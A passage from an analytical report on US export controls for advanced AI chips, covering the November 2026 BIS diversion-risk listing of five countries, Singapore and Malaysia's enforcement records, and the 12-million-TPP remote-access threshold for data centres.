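BIS dropped enforcement of the tiers in May 2025, before companies had to comply. It kept the October 2023 controls and issued guidance instead. According to Mondaq, BIS warned in the guidance that supplying advanced chips to any cloud provider that trains models for companies in arms-embargoed countries was a red flag for military use. The warning applied to customers everywhere and did not rate countries. For the next 18 months, an ordinary buyer in Malaysia or Brazil could again receive advanced chips without a licence.

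### November 2026: five countries and a diversion finding

The November 2026 rule is the first of these chip rules to name countries explicitly for diversion risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need licences for the first time. The requirement also covers transfers within each country. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the shipments every month.

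BIS describes the finding in two ways, and neither passage includes a figure. In its summary of the rule, BIS says the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which requires a normal level to compare them with. A few pages later, it calls them destinations with "an unacceptable risk of diversion". The second description is a decision about how much risk the United States will accept, and it could differ for two countries with the same rate of diversion.

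A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) traces the finding to concerns that licensed items are reaching China and other barred destinations without authorisation. Neither it nor Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports data or named cases to support those concerns.

It is also unclear what BIS counts as diversion here. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) interprets the rule as treating remote access as a form of diversion comparable to shipping chips. If rented computing power counts towards the finding, Malaysia's data centre boom is itself evidence; otherwise, the evidence has to come from cases of smuggled hardware like those prosecutors have brought.

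The cases described above only partly match the list of five countries. Malaysia and Singapore appear in several. Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are not named as transit countries in any of them, although the unnamed Southeast Asian country in the Super Micro case could be Indonesia or Thailand. India and Taiwan are not on the list, but C4ADS traced shipments through India, and Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over servers sent to China from Taiwan. Heavy chip imports help to explain why the four Southeast Asian countries are listed, but no public evidence cited so far explains why Brazil is.

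The US government may know more than it has published. Intelligence agencies can intercept a broker's messages, and BIS receives reports from exporters and from its own end-use checks. So the limited public evidence does not show that the finding is wrong, but it means Brazil's government has no published account to respond to.

It is also hard to tell who is responsible for the finding. BIS runs the licensing system and most of the end-use checks, so it would be the natural source of evidence on diversion, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over issuing the rule.

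#### Adding countries

The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries in consultation with either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The secretary could therefore designate a country without consulting the diplomats who deal with it. As summarized, the rule also does not require the secretary to consult the Defense Department, which ordinarily takes part in licensing decisions.

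A&O Shearman reports this power to add countries but mentions no procedure for removing them. BIS can remove a country by amending its rules, but a listed government has no certification to work toward like the one in the 2010 act.

#### Judging an application

BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), officials consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Most licence exceptions are unavailable.

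The last two factors resemble criteria in the 2010 act and concern the destination's government, so an applicant can do little about them. A Thai bank with a clean record and a well-guarded data centre may wait longer, or be refused, because Thai customs officers are slow to answer requests from Washington. This gives the bank a reason to lobby its government for better enforcement, which may be part of the purpose.

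The stated factors leave out the volume of diversion, the first criterion in the 2010 act. A country could improve its laws and cooperate fully while smugglers moved more chips through it than before. Officials could still weigh volume under the national security heading, but applicants cannot tell how much it counts.

#### Penalties for tolerating evasion

BIS also says it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences it lists are import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status for the country in the US export control system, and measures against the foreign persons involved. Those persons could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom American exporters generally cannot ship controlled goods without a licence.

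The consequences differ in reach. An Entity List designation applies to a particular company. Import restrictions could hurt a country's furniture makers or coffee growers, who have nothing to do with chips, which makes the threat more powerful but harder to justify as a measure against diversion. A lower status would affect trade in other controlled goods, which would matter to a country like Singapore that has long been in A:6.

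The word "tolerate" in the November rule is also open to interpretation. The 2010 act covered governments that were unwilling to stop diversion as well as those that had shown they could not. "Tolerate" suggests that a government chooses to allow diversion, but officials in Washington can have trouble distinguishing a country that ignores it by choice from one that has a busy port and few inspectors.

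### The present groups and their review policies

The November rule restored the October 2023 licensing rules for D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the five countries. Katten lists the 24 countries now in D:5. Ten are in Asia and the Middle East (China, North Korea, Burma, Cambodia, Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Yemen) and eight are in Africa (Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The other six are Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

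| Destination | Basis for the listing | Licence needed for advanced AI chips | Review policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D:5 countries and Macau | US arms embargo; Macau named separately | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for certain lower-performance chips to China and Macau | Katten; A&O Shearman |
| D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, A:5 and A:6 | National security or missile technology | Yes | Presumption of approval | A&O Shearman |
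| United Arab Emirates | Separate treatment since July 2026 | Yes, except between preapproved parties | Presumption of approval | A&O Shearman; Holland & Knight |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Diversion risk | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients | Case by case | National Law Review |
| All other countries | None | No, unless the buyer or use triggers another control | None for the destination itself | Katten |

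Two controls apply in every foreign country, in addition to the table. A sale to a restricted-country company faces a presumption of denial in most cases. A data centre that will give such companies more than 12 million TPP needs a licence, which BIS reviews case by case.

Suppose a local telecoms company orders 1,000 H100s for its own use. In Poland, the sale needs no licence. In Kazakhstan, if the country is still in its 2023 groups, the sale needs a licence and BIS presumes approval. In Indonesia, it needs a licence and BIS makes no presumption. If the company instead plans to rent all 1,000 chips to a developer in Beijing, the sale needs a licence in all three countries, because the chips' combined score is 1,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 million TPP.

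On paper, an application for Kazakhstan starts from a better position than one for Singapore. The history of the rules explains this better than a ranking of countries by diversion risk would. BIS wrote the presumption of approval in 2023 for countries it wanted to watch, and added the five in 2026 because it was worried about large chip flows already under way. Published approval rates would show whether the difference matters in practice.

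The rating also affects chip designers. National Law Review reports that the November rule makes it harder for foundries to treat a chip as uncontrolled when its designer is in one of the five countries, or has a parent there. BIS uses a different group of countries to decide which designers can qualify as "authorized". Holland & Knight points out that this group excludes designers with headquarters outside A:1, A:5 and Taiwan, including those in Israel. Israel is in A:6, so an Israeli data centre can import advanced chips without a destination licence, while an Israeli chip designer faces extra hurdles. BIS can reasonably treat a country as low risk as a buyer but suspect as a designer, so no single list shows how it rates a country.

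### Whether the criteria are published, measurable and open to appeal

BIS has published the list of five countries and the factors for judging applications from them, but no criteria for adding a country to the list. A government outside the five therefore cannot work out how close it is to being added. BIS can also impose controls without designating a country, by informing an individual company that it needs a licence for specified items.

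Diversion risk is hard to measure even in principle, because "risk" can mean either the number of chips diverted or the share diverted. Suppose that one country receives 500,000 chips and smugglers divert 25,000 of them (5%), while another receives 10,000 and loses 2,000 (20%). Someone worried about China's total computing power should worry more about the first country, which supplies more than twelve times as many smuggled chips. The second should be the greater concern for an official deciding on a single application, because each chip sent there is four times as likely to be diverted. The 2010 act refers to volume. BIS mostly chose large importers, although "higher-than-normal risk" sounds like a rate.

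Neither quantity can be observed directly. Epoch AI assumes that public cases capture between 10% and 80% of smuggling, but that range is for the whole world, and detection surely varies between countries. A country with active customs officers will produce more seizures and prosecutions than one that rarely inspects shipments, so if BIS rated countries by counting cases, it would penalise the country with better enforcement. Taiwan's prosecutions are evidence that servers were diverted through the island, and also that its authorities act when they find out. A usable measure would have to separate the amount of diversion from the strength of enforcement, perhaps by comparing a country's chip imports with the capacity of its data centres to run them, because that comparison does not depend on how hard the police look.

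Companies can appeal under the EAR, but countries cannot. An applicant refused a licence by BIS can appeal to a senior Commerce Department official, but cannot use that procedure to challenge a regulation such as the five-country requirement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies usually contest federal rules in court. WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's authority concern computing services, so they would not help a country object to licence requirements for physical shipments, which BIS has set by destination for decades.

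A government can submit comments for 60 days after publication, although the rule took effect before anyone had commented. It can also negotiate, which is probably the only remedy that matters for most governments and works better for those with something to offer.

### Diversion, alliance or bargaining position

Alliance with the United States does not fully explain the ratings. Thailand and Brazil were rated high risk even though the United States has designated both as major non-NATO allies and Thailand is also a treaty partner. Singapore was rated high risk although it hosts American warships. Alliance explains the 2025 list better than the 2026 one, but it does not explain Poland's rating in 2025.

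Diversion explains the inclusion of Malaysia and Singapore reasonably well. It also explains Indonesia and Thailand if rented computing power counts as diversion, since both imported enough chips to raise questions about who was using them. On the public evidence, it does not explain why Brazil is included or why India and Taiwan are absent. There may be good reasons for leaving those two out, such as small volumes in India or active prosecutors in Taiwan, but BIS has not given any.

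Bargaining is the hardest influence to test, because a threat that works leaves no public trace. Some features of the system would suit bargaining: the secretary can add a country quickly, the consequences extend to unrelated imports, and cooperation with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts in a country's favour. The July 2026 notice that eased controls for the United Arab Emirates, listed in BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, shows that a country in a group of concern can obtain better terms. But the same features would suit an honest effort to stop smuggling, because a regulator needs both incentives and threats to get foreign customs officers to open crates.

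The record shows at most that the November list began with a real concern about Southeast Asia and that officials kept wide discretion over where else to apply it. A company planning a cluster in an unlisted country should assume that Washington can withdraw the country's licence-free status at short notice.

### The case against publishing thresholds

There is a reasonable case for this discretion. Suppose BIS announced that it would designate any country whose chip imports exceeded its data centre capacity by 20%. Smugglers would spread their orders over several countries to stay below 20% in each, and governments could overstate their data centre capacity. A country at 19% would insist on licence-free trade even if officials had good intelligence of a large diversion being planned there.

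If engineers can design chips to get around a published limit, brokers can arrange shipments to get around one too. The October 2022 rules published limits on individual chips. A year later, BIS added a performance density test to prevent workarounds, including, as Mondaq quotes it, "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". According to Mondaq, BIS also kept a "gray zone" in which a chip below the new limit could still need prior notification if it defeated the purpose of the rule.

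The risk of helping smugglers is a good reason not to publish exact thresholds, but a weaker reason not to publish the factors. A smuggler would learn little from the factors, because he can guess that BIS considers the volume of diversion, the quality of customs enforcement and whether imports fit the electricity supply. The most useful information for him is which countries chips can be exported to without a licence, and BIS already publishes that.

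BIS has to keep its sources secret, because revealing one intercepted message would stop it from intercepting later ones. But it could still state which factor a country failed and brief that country's government privately on the details. EU member states do something similar when they tell one another why they refused an arms sale.

The 2010 act suggests that a written test can still leave officials a lot of discretion. Its list of criteria is open-ended ("criteria that include"), the president judges what counts as "substantial", and he can postpone the licence requirement while a government improves its controls. He would still have had to tell Congress which goods were being diverted. A comparable duty in the chip rules would have required officials to explain Brazil's rating in writing.

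## Rating a country from evidence: Singapore and Malaysia

BIS has not published its evidence against Singapore and Malaysia, but ministers and police in both countries have said enough publicly about the chip trade for an analyst to attempt a rating. This is worth doing partly because the two countries are exposed to different kinds of diversion, which BIS groups under a single label.

### Six indicators

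- Export control law: whether the country's own law forbids sending the chips on, and whether the penalty is large next to the profit.
- Prosecutions: whether police and prosecutors use the law, judged by what the cases contain as well as by their number.
- Access for foreign inspectors: whether American officials can visit a data centre, and whether they need the company's consent.
- Billing against installation: how many of the chips sold to buyers in the country actually run there.
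- Power against declared chips: whether data centres draw about as much electricity as the chips they report would need.
- Restricted-country companies: how many operate in the country as owners, buyers or tenants of data centres.

Laws, prosecutions and inspections are evidence about the government, while the other indicators are evidence about the trade it has to police. Even a capable government can face more of that trade than it can handle. How much weight each indicator deserves depends on which risk the analyst is assessing. Border controls and inspections matter most for smuggled hardware, and the identity of the tenants matters most for remote access.

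### Chips billed to Singapore and chips delivered there

The figure most often cited against Singapore is its share of Nvidia's sales. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*, but the Singapore government's own checks found that products physically shipped there made up less than 1%. The minister says in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* that the delivered chips mainly serve large companies and the government.

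In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, member of parliament Jamus Lim challenges the 1% figure by citing Nvidia's US filing, which gives total revenue of $91 billion for the nine months to October 2024. If the 22% and 1% shares held for all nine months, Nvidia billed about $20 billion to Singapore and delivered less than $1 billion worth of products there.

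Billing location is a poor guide to where chips end up because large companies often centralise their purchasing. Suppose an American cloud company runs its Asian procurement from an office in Singapore and orders servers for a data centre in Texas. Nvidia sends the invoice to Singapore and counts the sale there, although the servers never enter the country. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), Nvidia has said that many of its customers use Singapore entities to buy products bound for the United States and other Western countries.

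So the gap between 22% and 1% does not measure diversion, but it doesn't rule out diversion through Singapore, because servers that a Singapore company bought under false pretences and sent to Malaysia would fall into the same gap. To separate diverted servers from legitimate sales, an analyst would need the delivery address and final user for each large customer, which Nvidia and the server builders are better placed to supply than any ministry.

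Singapore's customs officers can inspect only some of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore. In CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says that many of these chips are either transhipped, passing through Singapore on the way to another country, or sent directly elsewhere. Officers can open a crate in transit, but not one shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia, even if a Singapore company paid for it.

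The billing figures are also two years old, and more recent trade data are too broad to replace them. The Business Times reports that Singapore's re-exports of integrated circuits rose 73.1% in the year to October 2026, but that category includes far more than AI chips.

### Singapore's law, prosecutions and offer of inspections

Singapore has export controls of its own but does not enforce American ones. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that companies should take foreign controls into account and that the government will act if they break Singapore law. Prosecutors therefore need an offence under Singapore law, and in the country's main chip case they have relied on fraud charges.

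That case began on 26 February 2025, when police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people (Singapore Police Force, *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation*, 2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. By July 2026 they had charged four people and four companies (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). Three of the four people were senior officers of the Aperia group of companies. They allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. The fourth, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out.

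The investigation then extended to Aperia's customers. In November 2026, the Singapore Police Force announced charges against another person and two more companies in *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). The two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions worth more than $100 million in total, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Police allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of crime. The authorities say the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips, but they do not claim that every server did.

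Сизов (2026), in *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia*, reports that the main defendant, Alan Wei, pleaded not guilty in July and that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the server builders of wrongdoing. The case is still before the courts 21 months after the first charges.

Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and each money-laundering charge up to 10. Police have also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. The fraud charges depend on a lie to a supplier, and none of the charges police list falls under export control law. A buyer who told Dell truthfully that its servers were going to a customer in Malaysia would not have committed this offence, whatever happened to the servers afterwards. Prosecuting the lie still has practical value, because the truth would have let Dell ask about the customer or refuse the sale.

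Singapore has offered more on inspections than on enforcement. BIS officials visited Megaspeed there in June 2025 for a check that the home affairs ministry calls voluntary. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced its new rule, Wong said his government could facilitate further American checks. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* also quotes him as saying of the advanced chips in Singapore's data centres, "We know exactly how they are deployed". A week later, he described work on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

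This is a real concession from a government that declines to enforce foreign controls itself. But the tracking covers only chips installed in Singapore, which are a small fraction of the chips billed there, according to 2024 figures. The servers in the fraud case, for example, left the country. The tracking claim would be more credible with a published count of the chips and the electricity they use.

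Evidence has also been slow to reach Singapore from the United States. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that from July 2025 it repeatedly asked American authorities for help in getting information from Super Micro and received little. The company says it has engaged with every Singapore request, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but it suggests that a country's prosecution record depends partly on what suppliers and foreign governments hand over.

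Some restricted-country companies certainly operate in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that on 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Three of the seven firms are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. The list does not show how much computing power such companies buy or rent overall.

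### Malaysia: fast growth and a rule on American chips

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the national news agency Bernama, reports that 55 of 117 approved projects had begun operating by 12 November 2026. The other 62 were not yet operating, which makes it harder to compare chip imports with working capacity.

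Malaysia's written rules go further than Singapore's towards enforcing American export controls. Malaysia has a general export control law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010. In July 2025 the trade ministry added requirements for the export, transit and transhipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). (Another version of the report gives July 2026, but Reuters also dates the controls to 2025.) As described, these requirements apply to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so they would not cover a Chinese developer who rents chips in Johor without moving any hardware.

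Malaysia's record of enforcing its law is less clear. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. He added that the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against such re-exports. That review is surprising, because the trade ministry had introduced requirements on these re-exports 16 months earlier. On 18 November Johari said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of US rules, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, which compiles Reuters and Bernama reports. Both statements could be true, because some re-exports may have been lawful. Together they suggest that the trade ministry does not know how many chips have left or whether they left legally.

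The government changed its position on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, just as quickly. Reuters reported on 12 November that Johari had no plans to investigate the company, and reported within a week that Malaysia was investigating it.

The airport seizures of June and October 2026 count in Malaysia's favour, but its record on prosecutions is less favourable. Several of the criminal cases described earlier involve servers that allegedly passed through Malaysia, yet prosecutors brought those cases in Singapore or the United States. After the first Singapore charges, Malaysian authorities began investigating whether anyone had broken Malaysian law in connection with those servers, according to VOI's *Three Men Accused Of Dell And Super Micro In Server Fraud Cases*.

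Johari has also invited American officials to ask his government to confirm where chips are. This is weaker than Singapore's offer, because the confirmation would rely on the ministry's records, which are sparse.

#### The planned disclosure duties

Malaysia intends to improve its records by law. Johari said on 12 November that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The requirement will cover only chips under US export control. The Digital Ministry expects to put its data-centre bill before parliament in 2027, so the trade ministry is still gathering information and has no details from operators about their customers in China.

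Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, finds that gap understandable. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), he says that operators had never had to report their customers and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them. Some operators may not know which machines they house or who uses them, because in a colocation centre the operator supplies the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own machines and may rent them out to others.

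Electricity readings would give officials a rough check on the declared chip numbers. For example, if a busy chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site that declares 10,000 chips should draw about 15 megawatts at full load. If the meter reads 25 megawatts, the site has undeclared equipment. A reading of 7 megawatts could mean that half the chips are gone, or that they are idle because the site lacks customers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that variation in chips' actual power use and a lack of physical audits could undermine the check.

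The exemption for other chips makes the problem worse. An operator could sell 5,000 Nvidia chips to a buyer in China and replace them with Chinese chips that together draw about the same power. The meter reading would still look right, and the operator would not have to declare the replacements. Officials could close this gap by requiring a count of all AI chips at a site, whatever their origin.

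Johari's plan to charge operators for power they reserve but do not use may make reserved capacity a slightly better guide to how many chips a site can run. An operator that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 will pay for all 100, which gives it a reason to book only what it needs.

### How the governments and analysts responded

Neither government directly contested the finding. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and exploring how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (The Business Times, *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). Wong expected to manage any loss of transhipment business, but he was more concerned about local companies and data centres that need the chips for their own use. On 17 November Singapore's digital minister met the head of BIS, and the two agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for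 access.

Malaysia's reply was more guarded. Johari told operators to comply and said he would ask Washington to clarify the licensing rules, particularly for data centres that serve third parties. He wanted names and shipping manifests before acting on the alleged re-exports, saying, "We cannot simply accuse."

Some analysts find the American concern reasonable. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says that in most reported cases of the past two years, chips or computing power reached Chinese companies through Southeast Asia. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, says that complex ownership, with private equity firms and pension funds among the investors, makes it hard to establish who controls a data centre.

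Wihardja's comparison of export control laws, however, is a reason not to treat the four Southeast Asian countries alike. She says Singapore and Malaysia have working legal frameworks, while Thailand has not fully implemented its own and Indonesia has no dedicated regime. A rating based on law would put Indonesia well below Singapore, but BIS gives both the same rating. Tan thinks risk also varies within Malaysia. In his view, it is concentrated in AI facilities with many advanced chips, especially those serving Chinese customers, and is much lower in conventional data centres.

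Others suspect that diplomacy affected the timing. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that the rule could give the United States a "fresh bargaining chip", since it came just before President Trump met President Xi. In CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, Eduardo Araral of the National University of Singapore argues that governments in the region should resist being pushed to choose between the United States and China. Both points are relevant to how freely Malaysia and Singapore will cooperate, though not to whether chips are being diverted.

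### A rough rating

Based on this evidence, an analyst might grade the two countries as follows. The grades are judgements, and a low grade means little cause for concern.

| Indicator | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Law and penalties | Medium: severe, but the charges so far depend on fraud | Medium: covers US chips specifically, but seems little tested |
| Prosecutions | Low: five people and six companies charged | High: seizures, but the known court cases are elsewhere |
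| Access for inspectors | Low: government offers to facilitate checks | Medium: government offers to confirm details |
| Billing against installation | High: most chips billed there went elsewhere in 2024 | No comparable figure |
| Power against declared chips | Officials say they track chips; no figures to test this | Officials are still gathering the data |
| Restricted-country companies | Medium: present, scale unclear | High: more capacity, some of it built for Chinese demand |

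Singapore's weakness is companies that buy chips on paper and ship them elsewhere. Onward shipment is also a concern in Malaysia, but the larger one is who uses the chips after they arrive. The public evidence supports a lower risk rating for a cluster built in Singapore than for a similar one in Johor, though it may support a higher rating for an order that a Singapore trading company places for delivery abroad. BIS reviews applications for both countries case by case, so its officials can make this distinction, although the published rating does not.

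### Using a rating to judge a single order

A country rating can help an official decide how seriously to take a warning sign, such as a buyer having registered its company only a few months ago. Suppose, as an invented example, that this sign appears in 80% of diverted orders and 20% of honest ones. It is then four times as common among diverted orders, but the chance that an order with the sign is being diverted also depends on how common diversion was to begin with.

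If *d* is the share of all orders that buyers divert, then

chance that a flagged order is diverted = 0.8*d* ÷ (0.8*d* + 0.2(1 − *d*))

For 1,000 orders in each of two invented countries, the results are:

| | 1 order in 100 diverted | 10 orders in 100 diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted orders with the sign | 8 | 80 |
| Honest orders with the sign | 198 | 180 |
| Chance that a flagged order is diverted | 3.9% | 30.8% |
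| Chance that an unflagged order is diverted | 0.3% | 2.7% |

An order showing the same sign has a 4% chance of being diverted in one country and a 31% chance in the other. An official with a limited number of inspectors should send them to the second country, because in the first they would visit about 25 honest buyers for each diverter.

The true diverted share is unknown for both Singapore and Malaysia, and it varies widely between groups within each country. In Singapore, it is surely lower for servers going to a government agency than for servers that a trading company sends abroad. An official who applies one national figure to both will treat the agency too strictly and the trading company too leniently.

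Even in the high-risk country, 180 of the 260 flagged orders come from honest buyers, so an official who refuses every flagged order will be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A new company in Kuala Lumpur may face more suspicion than an identical one in Warsaw because of what other Malaysian buyers have done. Delay alone can also hurt honest buyers. Hendrichs expects new projects to slip by months, and he notes that lenders will wait if a developer can't say when its chips will arrive.

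The buyer cannot change the national rate, but it can offer evidence that a diverter would struggle to match. Suppose that flagged buyers in the high-risk country can volunteer for an inspection that 90% of honest buyers and 10% of diverters would pass. Of the 260 flagged orders, 162 honest ones and 8 diverted ones would pass. The chance of diversion among orders that passed would be just under 5%, down from 31% and close to the figure for a flagged order in the low-risk country. An honest buyer would gain much less if the inspection were easy to fool. If half the diverters could pass by showing inspectors decoy servers, the chance would still be about 20%.

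## Checking the buyer and the data centre's customers

BIS cannot visit every buyer before a sale, so it leaves much of the checking to chip sellers. A seller must find out who the buyer is, who owns it and who will use the computing power. If the seller skips a question, BIS can still hold it responsible for what it would have learned by asking.

### Who is buying

The EAR contain a general list of warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, and many of them apply well to AI chips. For example, a customer may refuse to say what the goods are for, order goods that don't fit its business, turn down the installation and maintenance that other buyers want, or give a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. In the Janford case, prosecutors say a property company ordered hundreds of AI chips. Such an order should have raised questions about the company's line of business.

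A seller that sees a red flag has to stop and look for an explanation. If it finds a good one, it can go ahead with the sale. Otherwise, it should apply for a licence or drop the deal. It also can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance specific to advanced chips. One warning sign it listed was a cloud provider that trains models for companies in arms-embargoed countries. According to National Law Review, BIS also advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a 10-megawatt site can run about 6,700 chips.

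Asking about a buyer's electricity supply is useful because a grid connection is harder for a front company to fake than a website. Suppose a buyer orders 8,000 chips for a building with a 4-megawatt supply. The building can run about 2,700 of them, so the seller should ask where the other 5,300 are going. The buyer may have a second site or be upgrading the power supply, and the power company can confirm either.

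### Who owns the buyer

Since October 2023, the headquarters rule has required a seller to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. The seller therefore has to trace the buyer's ownership to its ultimate parent. A Malaysian operator may belong to a Singapore holding company that belongs to a group in Shenzhen, and the Malaysian company register might show only the holding company. Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a parent there counts too.

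When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies were unsure which older controls still applied. BIS restated the headquarters rule in 2026 to make clear that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the headquarters rule predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the newer rule never covered it. BIS added that genuine data centre operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

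Minority stakes are harder to assess. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singapore cloud company whose ultimate parent is American, the headquarters rule does not require a licence. But since November 2026, BIS has expected data centres to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in restricted countries, so the cloud company's answers still have to disclose the 30% stake.

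Lawyers are not sure how far this goes. Holland & Knight think BIS may now be reading "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted customers as including any company that persons in those countries own or control. If that is right, a Singapore company could fall under the rule because a founder in Beijing holds most of its votes. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the controls through restructurings and spin-offs. If only ownership counted, a Chinese group could sell 51% of its cloud subsidiary to a friendly buyer abroad and keep a veto over everything the subsidiary does.

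### Who will use the computing power

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. No licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides one.

The test applies to the data centre as a whole, so the chips in the order need not be the ones the restricted-country company will use. Under that wording, a site already over the threshold needs a licence to receive even one more server. A supplier also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign-made machine, because the *de minimis* allowance does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

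#### How many chips reach the threshold

By National Law Review's estimate an H100 scores 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

and a customer crosses the threshold at 758 chips. For Nvidia's newer B300, the estimate of 54,000 corresponds to 13,500 trillion operations a second at 4 bits:

13,500 × 4 = 54,000

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = 222.2

That makes 223 chips. Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, and three racks come to about 11.7 million TPP, so a fourth rack puts the customer over the threshold. As chips improve, the threshold will apply to smaller and smaller orders unless BIS raises it.

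WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. A site with 758 H100s draws only about 1.1 megawatts, compared with the 10 megawatts in the May 2025 guidance. An exporter that still looks closely only at large sites will therefore miss many that the threshold now covers.

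Whether the threshold is too low depends on what BIS wants to prevent. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for a year, 758 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so these chips would need more than two years to repeat it. A customer at the threshold could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, but it could adapt an existing model or run one for many users, and BIS lists running advanced models among its concerns.

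#### Linked sites and several tenants

Suppose an operator has one data centre in Johor and another in Batam, and rents 400 H100s at each to the same Chinese-owned customer. Each site provides

400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP

which is about half the threshold. If the sites are linked, BIS adds the two figures together and gets 12,665,600, so the operator's suppliers need a licence. If the sites are separate, neither reaches 12 million.

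A digital link is enough for sites to be counted together, and most cloud companies network their sites to balance workloads, so many will have to add up their capacity across borders. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve customers from restricted countries separate from the rest.

How to count the chips is less clear when two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 H100s each. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that restricted companies receive, in the plural, which suggests adding the tenants together. National Law Review describes access provided to "a company", which suggests counting each tenant separately. Adding them together is the safer approach for an operator.

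#### The older test of who uses most of a site

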